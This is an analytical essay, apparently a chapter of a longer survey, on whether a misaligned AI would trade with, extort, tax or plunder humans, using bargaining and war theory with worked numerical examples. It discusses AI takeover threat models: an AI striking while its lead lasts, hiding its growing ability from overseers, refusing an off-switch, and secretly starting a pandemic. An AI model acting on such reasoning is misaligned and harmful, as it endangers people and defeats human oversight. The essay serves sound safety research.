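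Barnett has offered two reasons why human wages might stay high. First, even if AIs wanted very few things made by people, demand for those things could support many workers in an enormous economy, much as the Amish earn money by selling novelty items. Second, if law or technical difficulty slowed the creation of new AIs, there could be too few workers, human or artificial, to use all the available machinery. Critics of the second point replied that workers will not be scarce if anyone can turn money into AI workers cheaply.

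The first point is harder to dismiss. If an AI wants a chair because a person made it, the AI can't save energy by making its own. Salib and Goldstein think that AIs trained on human writing might develop such tastes, though they call the idea speculative. But the taste would have to be strong enough to justify the resources needed to support people, and a few thousand chair makers might satisfy the AI.

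### Ants and mosquitoes

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls and chase other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. It could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for that much, which she thinks is cheaper than paying a person to sweep. We can't get most of these services by force, which only lets us kill ants and take their dirt and a little food.

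On her account, the obstacle to trading with ants is communication, and an AI would be able to communicate with us. It might have ideas we could not follow, but many useful bargains need only simple ones. If ants understood that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both they and we could gain.

Grace's argument shows that a huge difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. But her ants are better than we are at many jobs, such as crawling through pipes. She grants that AI systems will probably do everything people do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants could be to us. She hopes this happens later than AI's rise to power, so that people are still useful for various small jobs in the meantime.

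Even when communication is possible, it can take more effort than the trade saves. Filan imagines computer racks so intricate that explaining to a person which parts to clean, and with which broom, takes more effort than doing the job. Salib agreed that such effort can prevent a trade. For an AI a million times better than the one in the proofs example, the 8 proofs it saves by hiring the mechanic are worth less than a thousandth of a second of its time, so it would lose by hiring him if explaining the job took any longer than that.

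One of Grace's examples, telling ants that we won't kill them if they go somewhere else, isn't trade in the sense used here. It would be like asking a trespasser to leave if the ants were in our kitchen, but it would be extortion if they were in their own nest and we wanted the ground. An AI that could speak to us might use that ability to make us the same offer.

A more recent version of the argument replaces the ants with mosquitoes. People could offer mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood, perhaps from cattle, if they stopped biting us. Both species would gain, and the bargain fails only because mosquitoes cannot make agreements. A critic answered that we may soon be able to kill all mosquitoes. The argument's defender replied that killing them would not necessarily be the cheapest option. Eradication would be difficult and would harm the environment, and better technology might also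 lower the cost of stored blood.

We should compare costs, as in that reply, but a bargain with mosquitoes would require payment forever, while eradication would be a one-time cost. If the blood cost 1 a year and we discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, paying forever would be equivalent to paying 20 today. We would prefer eradication whenever it cost less than 20. A patient AI would likewise compare the one-time cost of using force against people to the value of all the land and energy it would gain afterwards.

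The mosquitoes also have nothing to sell except an end to the harm they do. People who could hurt an AI could likewise ask it to pay them not to, but they would lose that bargaining power as the AI became safer from them. A mechanic whose work the AI wanted would have bargaining power even if he couldn't hurt it.

### Having something to sell and keeping what one owns

So far the question has mostly been whether people would have something to sell. Whether they would keep what they already own is a separate question. Someone who owns a large farm can live comfortably without a job, and someone with useful skills can find work but still lose their farm to a stronger neighbour.

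*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses hamburgers and cat videos to show that an AI can gain from trading with a person but gain far more from using the person's energy itself. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy he spent on one. The post concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but does not itself protect them.

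In the post's example, the person can make 100 videos a day and the universe will last only one day. According to the post, the AI would try to take his energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. But by the post's own figures, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about one in 1,000, because trading for all 100 videos would save the AI 1,000 joules and the person has a million. Both thresholds assume that the AI loses only that day's trade if the attempt fails. The post also says that trade between countries is a poor guide to this case, because countries rarely differ so much in efficiency and most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild or bring under control.

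Yudkowsky's essay responds to the claim that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of the light to leave a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. Even if a biscuit were worth $77 to him, he would pay that much only if he couldn't get one for less.

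Barnett replied that workers trade with billionaires all the time and earn far more than $77. Countries with small armies, or none, also exist beside much stronger neighbours without being invaded. The usual explanation, he argued, is that war normally leaves a country worse off than compromise would, and he saw no reason to think a difference in intelligence changes this. As in his other writing, he expected AIs to get rich within the existing legal system.

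His example of the workers doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a billionaire hires people whose work he cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, and Yudkowsky expects that an AI could get our work more cheaply elsewhere. The countries without armies are a better example, since they keep their land whether or not their neighbours need their labour. They also expose a gap in the comparison with Arnault, who does not send $77 to strangers but does not rob them of it either. The comparison assumes that the sunlight already belongs to the AI, which Barnett disputes. Yudkowsky does not think that a superintelligent AI would regard anything as belonging to us.

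Another participant in that exchange argued that even if Barnett was right and AIs got rich peacefully, they could all have more later by agreeing to stop supporting people. By then the AIs would produce everything, and people would live on their investments or on taxes that the AIs paid. Barnett doubted that so many different AIs would agree on whom to rob, and thought they would fear becoming the next victims.

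If people could rely on their property rights, they would need comparative advantage less and less. With k at 10, a mechanic who owned a few solar panels could sell the energy he uses in an hour for up to 50 proofs, five times the most the AI would give for a repair. He could stop repairing computers and live on what his panels earn. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that his proposal for AI property rights differs from Salib and Goldstein's on this point, since they expect that AIs will still want to employ people.

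But if the AI took the energy by force, it would save the 50 proofs it would otherwise pay. The more the mechanic's property earns him, the more the AI would gain by robbing him. Selling the panels would not necessarily make him safer. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to buy resources from people for a time, but point out that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until the resources are sold. If the mechanic exchanged his panels for shares in an AI-run company, he would depend on the company to keep paying him dividends after he had nothing left that it needed.

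## Whether a bargain removes the reason to fight

People with nothing left to sell could still offer to spare an AI the damage of a war. If a fight would destroy things that both sides want, they can avoid the fight and divide what it would have destroyed.

Barnett relies on this argument from the study of war. Historians often explain a war by showing that one side expected to gain more than it lost. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on the likely outcome and not fight, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to agree.

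### How strength changes the terms

Take again the world of 100 units, in which a war would destroy 30 and the winner would take the other 70. An AI with a chance p of winning can expect 70p from war, and people can expect 70(1 − p). The AI will accept any peace that gives it at least 70p. People will accept any peace that leaves them at least 70(1 − p), which means giving the AI at most 30 + 70p. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if the AI's share x satisfies

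$$70p \le x \le 30 + 70p.$$

The range of shares that both sides prefer to fighting is 30 wide whatever the AI's chance of winning, because war would destroy 30. If that chance is 95 per cent, both sides do better than they would by fighting when the AI's share is between 66.5 and 96.5.

When the AI's holding was fixed at 30, it went to war as soon as its chance of winning passed 43 per cent. If the two sides can bargain, people can prevent that war by making a transfer to the AI. The transfer needed is 0.8 when the AI's chance of winning is 44 per cent, 12 at 60 per cent and 36.5 at 95 per cent. No war breaks out, and the transfers grow smoothly as the AI gets stronger. But they are extortion, since people make them only because the AI could fight. Bargaining can therefore prevent a sudden war and still leave a level of ability above which the AI gains from coercion.

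Within the range, the terms depend on who can make the final offer. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, people would keep 33.5 if they could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 3.5 if the AI could make one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) studies the case in which the threatened side makes the offer. If that side knows exactly how strong its opponent is, it always does better to concede than to fight, however much it has to give up.

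| AI's chance of winning | What people keep if war would destroy 30 | What people keep if war would destroy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 to 65 | 49.5 to 50.5 |
| 95% | 3.5 to 33.5 | about 5 to 6 |
| 100% | 0 to 30 | 0 to 1 |

Against an AI that is sure to win, people can keep at most what the war would destroy. If the AI finds a way to win that destroys only 1, people can keep at most 1. The AI may still prefer a deal to a war, but the deal could be very bad for people.

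### A share too small to live on

One critic of Barnett accepted that an AI would rather negotiate than fight, but asked whether people could survive on what they would get. Barnett had suggested that people might still be well off with a tiny share of the world's resources. The critic pointed out that they would need far more than 0.01 per cent of what exists today. At Bangladesh's population density, eight billion people would cover four or five per cent of the world's land, and farming now takes up about a third.

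Suppose people need 10 of the world's 100 units of resources to stay alive. An AI that was sure to win a war, and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, would offer them a peace treaty that left them at most 1 unit. They would starve under that treaty, so they would have little reason to sign it.

Economic growth could change this. If the economy became a thousand times larger, the same 10 units would be 0.01 per cent of it, and an AI might give up that much to avoid even a very small war. The danger is therefore greatest early on, when people's needs still take up a large share of the economy. The critic adds that an AI that wants to expand would value early resources most, because giving them up also slows its growth. But an AI would also be less certain of winning at that stage, and human work would be worth more to it.

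People could ask for more if fighting them would leave the AI with less. The critic doubted that resistance would do this, because killing people would take far fewer resources than people consume. People might instead threaten to destroy things the AI wanted, perhaps with a device that went off automatically if the AI attacked. A device that could destroy 20 units would let people keep up to 20 units, even against an AI that was sure to win, as long as the AI could not disarm it. But the critic thought even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough once the AI had spread its computers widely.

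### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon gives three reasons rational parties can end up at war even though a better deal exists. They may have private information that they have reason to hide or misstate, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Barnett has said he sees no good reason to expect any of these between people and AIs.

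Suppose that a war would destroy 30 of the 100 units at stake, and that the AI puts its own chance of winning at 95 per cent while people put it at 50 per cent. The AI expects to get 66.5 on average by fighting, so it will accept no less. People expect to keep 35, so they will give up no more than 65, and no division satisfies both. With a loss of 30, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate exceeds people's by more than about 43 percentage points. With a loss of 1, a gap of just over one point is enough. So the less damage a war would do, the more closely the two sides have to agree about who would win it for a deal to be possible.

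Rational parties could in principle settle such a disagreement by comparing their evidence, but Fearon argues that each may gain by misleading the other. A weak AI gets better terms if it seems strong. A strong AI could prove its strength by revealing how it would break into a country's power grid, but people would then fix the vulnerability.

People would have to guess how strong the AI is, which can lead them to risk war. Suppose they know only that its chance of winning is either 50 or 90 per cent. An offer of 63 would satisfy the AI in both cases and leave people with 37. An offer of 35 would satisfy only the weaker AI. It would leave people with 65 if the AI accepted, but with 7 on average if the AI was the stronger kind and fought. If people think the AI is 60 per cent likely to be the weaker kind, the low offer would leave them with about 42 on average, which is more than 37, so they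 make it and run a 40 per cent risk of war.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives many reasons to expect mistaken estimates. A score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability can't be converted into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought a war between humans and AI, and weapons that work on human bodies may do nothing to a computer program. Even the people who build AI systems know little about how those systems reach their decisions.

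These difficulties could lead both sides to the same uncertain estimate, which would not prevent a deal. But Goldstein thinks people and AIs would also analyse the evidence differently, and that many people would assume an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. People who were certain of winning would offer even a strong AI nothing beyond the 30 it already had. The AI could correct them by demonstrating its strength, but a demonstration large enough to convince them might do serious harm or warn them of an attack.

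Powell doubts that private information explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength well. He also cites the British government, which was unsure of Hitler's aims through most of the 1930s and went to war in 1939, after it had become more confident that his aims were ones it was unwilling to satisfy.

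Better tests of AI ability might therefore prevent some wars and cause others. A test could convince people that an AI was weaker than it claimed, or that it would soon be much stronger than they were.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

A deal can fail because one side cannot commit to keeping it after growing stronger. Suppose the world produces 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year would destroy 30, and the winner would take the remaining 170 from the two years. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning this year and will have a 95 per cent chance next year.

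People can expect 153 from fighting now, which is 90 per cent of 170. Peace is as good for them only if they get all 100 this year and at least 53 next year. The AI would be willing to promise this, because it would keep 47 over the two years and can expect only 17 from war. But next year the AI could expect 66.5 from fighting, so it would leave people no more than 33.5. People can foresee this, so they attack now.

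In this example, people start the war because their position is weakening. They do so when the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning, far below the 43 per cent at which it would begin to gain from using force. An AI that expected people to attack might try to strike first, even with poor odds.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance rose to 67 per cent or less, the AI would still leave people their 53 next year, and a deal could be made. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of this kind lie behind several types of war that other writers had treated separately. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. A shift in power can also make an earlier promise no longer worth keeping, as happened with many treaties between the United States and Native American nations.

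Goldstein expects large shifts in power between people and AIs because AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly help build their own successors. He worries most about sudden shifts, and cites earlier work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to bargain through gradual ones.

People might attack an AI that runs on its owner's computers by switching it off. They would lose much less by doing this than the 30 in the example, so they would need less provocation. A misaligned AI would then have a strong reason to hide how able it was about to become, which makes the problem of private information worse.

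Some concessions are hard to make because they shift power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Goldstein's examples for AI are an off-switch and a right to improve itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while letting it improve itself slightly would slightly weaken the people it negotiates with. Even giving the AI computer chips would put it in a stronger position to demand more.

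An advantage in striking first can also make promises worthless. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's reasoning: a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large, rapid loss of power. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. In the 100-unit example, each side can expect 56 from attacking first, and no division of the 100 units can give both sides that much. Peace is possible if the first attacker wins no more than 71 per cent of the time. But if war would destroy only 1 unit, even a 51 per cent chance for the first attacker makes peace impossible.

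### A lead that will not last

An AI that expected to lose its advantage would have its own reason to attack while it still had it. One participant in a discussion with Barnett imagined a misaligned AI that briefly pulls ahead of people. People could use other powerful AIs to learn how to build systems that shared their goals, and those systems would soon erase its lead. Its developers might also replace it with a newer model that had different goals.

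The two-year example works for this case too. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 95 per cent this year and 10 per cent next year. It can expect 161.5 from fighting now. Even if people gave it all 100 this year, they would give up no more than 37 next year, so the best peace it could get is worth 137. It therefore attacks even if people offer it everything they can.

If the AI's chance of winning this year were 80 per cent, it could expect 136 from war. A deal would barely be possible, and people would have to hand over at least 99 of this year's 100. The participant doubted that anyone could arrange such a large transfer of power so quickly, and noted that an AI relying on surprise could not easily hold long negotiations first.

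Barnett answered that this argument assumes a conflict between all misaligned AIs on one side and people with their loyal AIs on the other. He expects many competing groups with no clear division between them. But he agreed that the timing problem was real, and found it a significantly stronger argument for a sudden takeover than the others. He hopes that institutions flexible enough to give AIs legal rights would reduce the problem.

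An AI's strength alone therefore does not determine whether it would fight. If two AIs have the same chance of winning, one might wait because it expects to grow stronger, while the other might fight now because it expects its developers to replace it soon.

### Goods that cannot be divided, and the cost of keeping watch

Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing of his three explanations. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, but his rival can accept land or money instead. The two sides could also take turns or draw lots.

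Powell argues that the real difficulty is again trust. Suppose an AI and people both want something worth 100 that they cannot share, and a war would reduce its value to 70. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 66.5 to the AI and 3.5 to people, on average. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 95 to the AI and 5 to people, so both should prefer it. But if people won the draw, the AI could ignore the result and fight, and it would still have a 95 per cent chance of winning.

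Human survival raises a similar problem, because a share too small to live on may be worth no more to people than nothing. In principle they could still accept a gamble between dying out and keeping enough to live on, but they would have to trust the AI to honour the result if they won.

Powell also points out that keeping the peace uses up resources when each side has to guard against the other. Suppose that an AI is sure to win a war that would destroy 30 of the 100 units at stake. If it keeps the peace, it has to spend 2 a year protecting its computers from sabotage and watching for rival AIs that people might build. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that spending has a present value of 40. Even if people handed over all 100, the AI would be left with 60, less than the 70 it could get by fighting. People could reduce the AI's spending on guarding by giving up their weapons and AI laboratories,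 but the AI would need some way to check that they had, and people would then have no means of holding it to its side of the deal.

### Keeping a war small

If war comes, both sides may still want to limit it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a simple game to show why this is hard. Each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore expects to do better with limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it too.

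The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies reach such an understanding through focal points, features of the situation that each side notices and expects the other to notice. A shoreline is a more natural place to stop than a line two-thirds of the way across a plain. "No nuclear weapons" is a clearer rule than a limit on the size of bombs.

Goldstein thinks many focal points would be missing in a war with AIs. Armies spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI might have no civilians, cities or territory. Its data centres might also stand inside human cities, which would make it hard for people to attack the AI without killing other people.

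He suggests creating focal points in advance. People could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or publish a price list that matched each human city to a group of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A territory might give the two sides a border to respect, but it would also be a base that people could not easily inspect. A price list would deter an AI only if the AI could not replace the computers cheaply.

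Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because bargaining theory explains little about conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. He considers this a wide middle range. A reader of the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* disputed that, arguing that if AI systems passed through the range quickly, there would be little time to use his remedies. Another reader thought that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival person, and so impossible to negotiate with.

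### Extortion that can happen again

As Steven Byrnes warned, an AI that people paid not to release a pandemic could soon demand more. How much it could eventually take depends on what it threatens to do. If an AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning threatens war over everything, its threat stops being believable once it holds more than 42, because war is worth only 42 to it. A threat to release a pandemic may stay believable, since the AI can still release one after being paid. The limit is then how little people will accept. They can expect 28 from a war, so they would rather fight than keep less. Repeated extortion can push them down to 28, the worst end of the bargaining range for them, but no lower unless the AI grows stronger. If its chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, that minimum would fall to 3.5.

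Several AIs could make matters worse even if each was weak. Someone who pays one extortionist gets no promise from the others, and may show them that threats work.

Byrnes also argues that some harms are never bargained over. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth from 30 units to 60 by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. Going ahead would leave it with 36 units on average, a gain of 6. People would happily pay it 6 units not to start the pandemic, but it can't ask for the money without revealing what it could do, and people would then watch it closely or shut it down.

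Fearon's argument assumes that both sides know they have a dispute, so it does not cover this case. Detection would help more than negotiation. If the chance of getting caught rose above 50 per cent, the AI in the example would do better not to start the pandemic.

Barnett replied that dishonest methods usually fail because societies have learned to punish them. When a new method works, others copy it until the rules change, as schools may have to change theirs now that students cheat with ChatGPT. This is a reasonable account of cheating in exams, where a school can make mistakes for several years and recover, but it is less reassuring about a pandemic, which may not leave time to recover from mistakes.

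Byrnes thinks Barnett also overlooks why people follow rules. Most people never look seriously for profitable crimes, because they care a lot about fitting in with those around them. He doubts that powerful AIs would share this concern. If he is right, the record of human agreements makes agreements with AIs look more reliable than they would be, since some human agreements held because the parties would have been ashamed to break them.

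### Who could enforce a deal

Besides focal points, Goldstein proposes better tests of AI abilities relevant to war, more research into how AI systems work, and war games, all to reduce disagreement about who would win. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI abilities grow and how far AI systems can improve one another. In the two-year example, a limit that kept the AI's chance of winning at 67 per cent next year would prevent war. But AI companies and governments would each gain by exceeding the limit, so somebody would have to enforce it as well.

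He would also give AIs property and contract rights, so that both sides would lose trade by fighting, and let them take part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight each other. Nobody knows whether that would stay true if some of the voters were AIs. An AI that could copy itself could have as many votes as it liked unless the voting rules changed.

He also suggests building AIs with very different designs, so that they would find it hard to join forces. This would make a united attack less likely but a treaty harder to keep, because if no AI can speak for the rest, people have to make a separate deal with each of them.

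A more recent proposal would use AI itself to enforce promises. Within a country, people can trust a contract with a stranger because a court will punish whoever breaks it, but no court has that power over rival states. Under the proposal, states could give control of their weapons to an AI built to follow agreed rules indefinitely. They could train it jointly, inspect it and share custody of it, so that no state had to trust another's word.

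This might help rival states more than it would help people facing a misaligned AI. In the two-year example, the enforcer would have to make the AI leave people 53 next year, when the AI has a 95 per cent chance of beating them. The enforcer would need to be strong enough to defeat that AI, and people would need to be confident that it would not take the 53 for itself. They would therefore have to solve the problem of building a trustworthy AI first. Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that inspecting an AI's internal numbers does not reveal how it will behave, and that someone could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system. They argue that checks need only be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. One critic answered that higher stakes could instead make each side so afraid of losing that it attacks before any agreement is ready.

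People could also make deals with misaligned AIs that are still weak, for example by paying an AI to admit its real goals. The AI would then have to trust a stronger party, because its developers could retrain it and keep the money once it had confessed. Legal rights for the AI would make the developers' promise to pay more believable, if courts enforced those rights against them.

The timing of a lasting agreement would matter a great deal, because a treaty that nobody could later break would preserve the terms the parties' strength allowed when they signed it. If people signed when the AI had an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 of the world's 100 units, they could keep at least 35. If they waited until the AI was sure to win and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, they could keep at most 1.

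## Why a party able to take everything might take only part

In most of the bargaining examples, wealth is a fixed stock. But people produce new wealth every year, and they would produce much less if they expected to lose all of it. An AI that wanted next year's output would have a reason to leave them something this year, even if they could not resist it.

### Bandits who settle down

The economist Mancur Olson came to this idea while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. As he recounts in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army against bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most of Feng's subjects seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson because Feng robbed the same people year after year, while roving bandits soon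 moved on.

Mancur Olson argues that farmers who expect to lose everything plant little, so roving bandits find little to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take a regular share of each harvest. The farmers keep the rest, so they go on planting, and over the years the bandit collects more than he could by plunder. He also gains by preventing murder and building roads, since both raise the output he taxes.

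Olson calls this stake in other people's future output an encompassing interest. He compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. But a rancher also slaughters his cattle when that is worth more to him than keeping them alive.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a model. Let Y be the output of the people a ruler controls, t the share he takes in tax, and G his spending on public goods such as roads and courts. Output rises with G and falls as t rises, because people work and invest less when they keep less. The ruler chooses t and G to make

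$$tY - G$$

as large as possible. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, set out the conditions for his best choice. He raises the tax rate until a further small rise would lose him as much through lower output as it gained him through the higher rate. He spends on public goods until the last unit of spending brings in one more unit of tax.

Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 if untaxed, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A 20 per cent tax and an 80 per cent tax each bring in 16. The ruler does best at 50 per cent, which brings in 25. His subjects keep 25 and never produce the other 50. At that rate, he will pay for a road only if it raises output by at least twice what it costs him, because he gets half of the increase.

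Such a ruler raises taxes until a higher rate would bring in less. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain taxed about this heavily. Subjects are protected because they can respond to higher taxes by producing less. If they would keep producing 100 as long as they were left with 10 to live on, the ruler would take 90.

The ruler's subjects could not easily make up for his neglect of public goods, either. Azfar and McGuire show that if he let a region elect its own government with power to tax, that government's best choice would be to do nothing, because his tax would already be so high that another would cost people more than the services it paid for were worth to them.

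A ruler who also earns an income in the market takes less, since he loses some of that income when taxes discourage production. McGuire and Olson prove that a ruling majority with a large enough share of market income takes nothing for itself through taxes. In the example, a ruler who earned a third of all market income would do best with a 25 per cent tax, and one who earned half would not tax at all. The result may not hold for AIs that owned much of the economy, because it assumes one tax rate for everybody, and an AI could tax people while exempting its own businesses.

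Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) casts doubt on the idea that real dictators behave like profit-maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao. An AI that wanted only resources might fit Olson's theory better than they did, but one with strong views about how people ought to live might fit it just as badly.

### When punishment stops working

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position, then weakens that position step by step.

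At the start, governments can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI gains most by stealing zinc unpunished, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. It therefore buys whenever it expects people to punish theft. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by doing so than by letting it stand. If they would lose 5 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will act against a theft that would lose them 20 but not against one that would lose them 3. An AI could therefore get away with small thefts. People who expected to deal with it again might still punish these as a warning, but Thompson considers only a single round.

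Thompson then supposes that the AI can evade or undo any punishment. The AI immediately stops buying zinc, because it can get zinc without paying. So even in his optimistic paper, the AI switches from trade to coercion at the point where punishment stops working. He is optimistic about how much the AI would take after that.

Suppose that several AIs of this kind each control a territory, and that people can move between territories. If the local AI takes everything, some people leave for good, and it loses the zinc they could have produced. They would stay if it took only part, so a patient AI does that in order to keep taking from them.

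This works only if a rival takes less, as Thompson assumes, and the AIs do not agree to treat people equally badly. The AI must also want something that people can take with them when they leave, such as their tools and skills. If it wanted only the ore in the ground, it would benefit from their leaving, because it would not have to remove them.

Several AIs taking from the same people would leave them worse off than one would. In the earlier tax example, two bandits who set their tax rates separately would each take a third of output. Production would fall to about 33, the bandits would get 22 in total, and people would keep 11. A single bandit would get 25 and people would keep 25.

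### How patient a monopolist must be

If people cannot leave, the outcome depends on whether the AI gains more by taxing them or by plundering them. Let T be what it gets each year if it taxes, and S what it gets in the year it takes everything. Let s be what it gets in each year after a plunder, when people have less reason to produce and perhaps fewer tools. The discount factor δ is the value today, to the AI, of one unit received next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient AI.

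Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S this year plus s in every later year. The AI does at least as well by taxing if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of plundering. The denominator is the drop in its income from the year it plunders to each year after. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the discount factor must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for taxing to be worth as much as plundering. With a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and plundering 290, but with a factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110.

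An AI would have to be very impatient to value next year's income at less than two thirds of this year's. Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient, because a program with backup copies has no natural lifespan. One proposal is to build AIs that care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this because such an AI would be more likely to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

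But a long-lived party can still have a low effective discount factor if it might lose power. Olson points out that a king who expects to lose his throne soon has the incentives of a roving bandit. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.95 but also a 35 per cent chance each year of losing control to a rival. Next year's income is then worth only about 0.62 as much to it as this year's, which is low enough that it plunders.

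Fast growth has a similar effect. If an AI could double its resources every year by investing them, a unit of resources received next year would be worth only half a unit received today, however long the AI expected to last. It would plunder people and invest the proceeds, unless their output was also growing very fast.

Even a perfectly patient AI would never trade with people in this case. Thompson assumes that taxing people brings in more each year than trading with them, because the AI pays nothing for what it taxes. The AI would instead extort people on terms that keep them productive. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, and expects a patient AI to give its slaves food, health care and education if this raised what it could take from them. It would have no such reason to look after people too old or ill to repay the cost.

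Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by promising a fixed tax, so that people would invest more. But Olson argues that subjects can never fully trust an autocrat's promise, because nobody in the country can make him keep it. He traces England's secure property rights after 1689 to a stalemate in which no leader could defeat all the others. An AI without rivals would face no such stalemate.

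### An AI that could do without people

The argument for restraint depends on T being greater than s, meaning that the AI gets more each year by taxing people than it would after plundering them. Thompson assumes this, reasoning that people would keep a comparative advantage in producing zinc.

But the mechanic kept his comparative advantage in repairs even when the energy he used was worth more than his work. An AI that took over people's land, mines and power stations could run them with its own machines. Better machines would make s higher.

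| Yearly income after plunder (s) | Discount factor at which taxing pays, if S = 100 and T = 40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 or more |
| 25 | 0.80 or more |
| 39 | 0.98 or more |
| 40 or more | none |

If s is 50, plundering gives the AI 100 this year and 50 in every later year, while taxing gives it 40 a year. Plundering leaves it better off every year, so people are not protected however patient the AI is.

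The machines would cost something, which again gives the AI a reason for restraint, but greater patience no longer always favors it. Suppose the AI could raise s from 10 to 50 by spending 200 on machines to replace people. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would plunder people without replacing them. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would tax them, because taxing is worth 400 and replacing them is worth 350. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would replace them, because that is worth 850 and taxing is worth 800. It taxes only if its discount factor is between 0.67 and about 0.93.

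Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs is therefore right only while people are hard to replace. Once an AI can replace them by spending resources, a more patient AI is more willing to do so.

The change could also be sudden, even if the AI's strength relative to people stayed the same. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would tax people while the machines cost more than 150, and replace people once the cost fell below that. If the cost fell below 80, no AI would tax people, whatever its discount factor.

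Human rulers have rarely been able to take everything. *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* gives the example of a dictator who cannot seize everyone's land because he cannot farm a million acres without people to do the work. But a majority of a million and one farmers could seize the minority's land, since each of them might happily farm two acres instead of one. Even a single AI would be in the majority's position if it had enough machines to do the work.

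Olson says that hunting and gathering tribes had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond what they ate to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI might likewise find that people were not worth ruling but still want the land they lived on.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome for people requires an AI that they can't punish or escape and that cares little about the future. The replacement cases show that a patient AI can produce the same outcome. He also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and argues that it would have little reason to steal but might harm them through pollution. People could pay it to pollute less, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But they could pay only with something that the AI wanted and couldn't take.

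### Goods that do not exist yet

Thompson's last case is a single encounter, in which the AI expects no future income from the people it meets and so has no reason to keep them productive. Here he relies on Leeson's account, in *Trading with Bandits* (2007), of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

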